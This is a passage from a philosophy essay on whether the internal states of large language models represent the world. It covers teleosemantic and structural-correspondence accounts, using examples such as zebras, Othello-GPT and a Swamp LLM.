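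In the final version of their paper, published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière state two conditions. An inner state must stand in a suitable causal or informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. They thus keep a causal condition and add the appeal to function that Stampe's theory seemed to need, with training in place of natural selection.

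Coelho Mollo and Millière think that the first condition is easy to meet, because people who live in the world wrote the training text. The model therefore depends on people who already have thoughts about zebras, but so does a reader who knows zebras only from books. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, other people's thoughts may help explain how a state of the model came to be about zebras, but nobody needs to interpret the state for it to be about zebras now. In that sense its content would be underived.

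### Two stages of training

The second condition is harder to meet, because training on text rewards only predicting the next token correctly. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on fine-tuning, which comes later. Suppose that the raters always prefer the answer that contains more truths and fewer falsehoods. If a state carries information about zebras and this makes the model's answers truer, fine-tuning will tend to preserve the state. The state then has the function of carrying information about zebras, and it fails to perform that function when it leads the model to output the claim that a zebra has spots.

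The state must have helped often enough to explain why it is still there, as with Millikan's honeybees, but the model doesn't have to be reliable. This is an advantage over Stampe's formula, which required conditions in which the system would never make a mistake.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more cautious claim about the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Descriptions of situations far outnumber the situations themselves, so a model that tracks the situation can predict text with fewer resources than one that memorises the descriptions. Training may therefore favour states that track what the text is about. This is most plausible for board games, where fixed rules connect the moves with the position, and they use Othello-GPT as their example. They expect prediction alone to ground a general language model's states only in limited areas, if at all.

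Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure that contributes little to what makes these models impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether they have states that are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are different things, since some very simple animals have states with content and a complex system could produce impressive results without any. This seems a good answer, because neither of their conditions concerns how well a system performs.

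A more awkward consequence is that networks with identical weights can differ in what they represent. Suppose that someone sets a new network's weights at random and they happen to match those of a fully trained model. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this "Swamp LLM", named after the creature in the swamp, represents nothing, because its states have no history and so no functions. They also consider a model that receives only the first stage of training but happens to end up with the weights that fine-tuning would have produced. Its states would have only whatever content training on prediction can provide.

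This is close to the result that Søgaard found absurd. Part of his complaint was that people copy models all the time. But a copy has its weights because training selected them in the original, so it can share the original's history. The remaining cases are models that get their weights by accident, which never happens in practice. Fodor would still regard these cases as a reason to make content depend on how a system responds now.

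### The zebra or the rater's belief?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* accepts the appeal to function but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that features that arise from predicting text represent facts about which words occur together. Fine-tuning then redirects these features towards the beliefs people have expressed in texts and in their judgments of the model's answers.

Lakeside Zoo has fooled raters into believing its mules are zebras, so they reward the answer "zebras". The rewards would change if the raters changed their minds while the animals stayed the same, but not if the zoo secretly replaced the mules with real zebras. Training therefore seems to select states for their relation to what raters believe, with the animals mattering only when they affect those beliefs.

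Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the same is true of eyes. Natural selection favoured visual systems that helped animals to deal with what was in front of them, but a visual system responds to the image on the retina. A change in the image alters the response even if the scene stays the same, while a change in the scene that leaves the image the same has no effect. We don't conclude from this that vision represents only images. On Neander's principle, a system can have the function of responding to distant things *by* responding to something nearer, and raters' beliefs might be the nearer thing here.

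The two cases differ, however, because a lion that mistakes a painted rock for a zebra goes hungry, whereas the model is rewarded even if the raters at Lakeside Zoo are wrong. A rater who later discovered the paint might correct the mistake, and most raters' beliefs about zebras are presumably true for good reasons. But selection depends directly on the rater's judgment, and the facts about zebras can affect it only through that judgment. The objection therefore seems to me stronger than the corresponding objection about eyes, although it does not prove that a state selected in this way can represent only beliefs.

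Some recent networks avoid the problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention models such as Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and records of a robot's movements. Training can preserve some of their states because these help the robot choose actions that bring about a certain result in the world, such as a cup ending up on a shelf. That result doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it. They add that attaching a language model to a robot is not enough if the robot's movements play no part in training the model.

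### Matching the world's structure

Content might also come from structural correspondence, which need not involve causes or selection. On a map, the relations between points match the relations between places. Perhaps a model's states represent things in the same way, because the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. Williams notes that Søgaard has defended claims about what models represent on this basis.

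The difficulty is that one structure can fit many things. Suppose a model has activations A, B and C for three words. A and B are one unit apart, and C is four units from each. These distances match the similarities between zebras, horses and cars, if zebras closely resemble horses and neither is much like a car. They also match the distances between three villages, two of them a kilometre apart and the third four kilometres from both. The pattern alone doesn't determine whether A represents zebras or a village.

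A larger system of states will match fewer things by accident, but size doesn't always help. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees moves F5 to C4, leaves the four starting discs looking the same, and turns every legal game into another legal game. A state that represents F5 therefore has the same place in the structure as one that represents C4. We can tell them apart in Othello-GPT because the token "F5" activates one and "C4" the other, but this distinguishes them by their causes rather than their structure.

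The text itself is an even more troublesome match for a text-trained model. The model learned from the text that zebras are more like horses than like cars, so the same relations must exist in some form among the words. If the model shares a structure with the animals, it probably shares that structure with descriptions of them too.

Williams concludes that a structural correspondence alone isn't enough for content. The system must also use the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. This excludes many accidental matches. If a traveller finds the way around Paris with a map, the map's match with the streets explains the success. The map might also happen to match the drains of another city, but that match doesn't explain the traveller's success.

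The remaining challenge is that a text-trained model's only task seems to be producing text. If success means writing what people would have written, then the model's match with the text explains its success, and the animals the text describes are irrelevant. Williams still argues that text-trained models might represent things in the world, and that whether they do is an open empirical question.

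The taxi experiment by Vafa and colleagues suggests a way to investigate this question. Their models only wrote lists of directions, but a list counted as correct if the streets of Manhattan allowed the route. When a model gave correct directions despite detours, a correspondence with the streets would help explain its success. However, the researchers checked the routes against a computerised map, so one could say the correspondence was with the map rather than the streets.

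Of the theories considered here, only the purely structural one sets no causal condition on what a model's inner states represent. Williams's requirement is not itself a causal condition, but it may introduce one, because it's hard to see how a system could succeed at a task in the world without affecting the world or being affected by it. Suppose a visitor asks a model how to approach the striped animal in a pen, and the model gives sound advice about zebras. If the animal is a zebra, the match between the model's states and real zebras helps to explain why the visitor comes to no harm. If it is a painted mule, the advice may be useless, which would give us a reason to say that ZEBRA had misrepresented the animal. But it is the visitor who succeeds or fails, and the outcome doesn't affect the model unless somebody reports it back.
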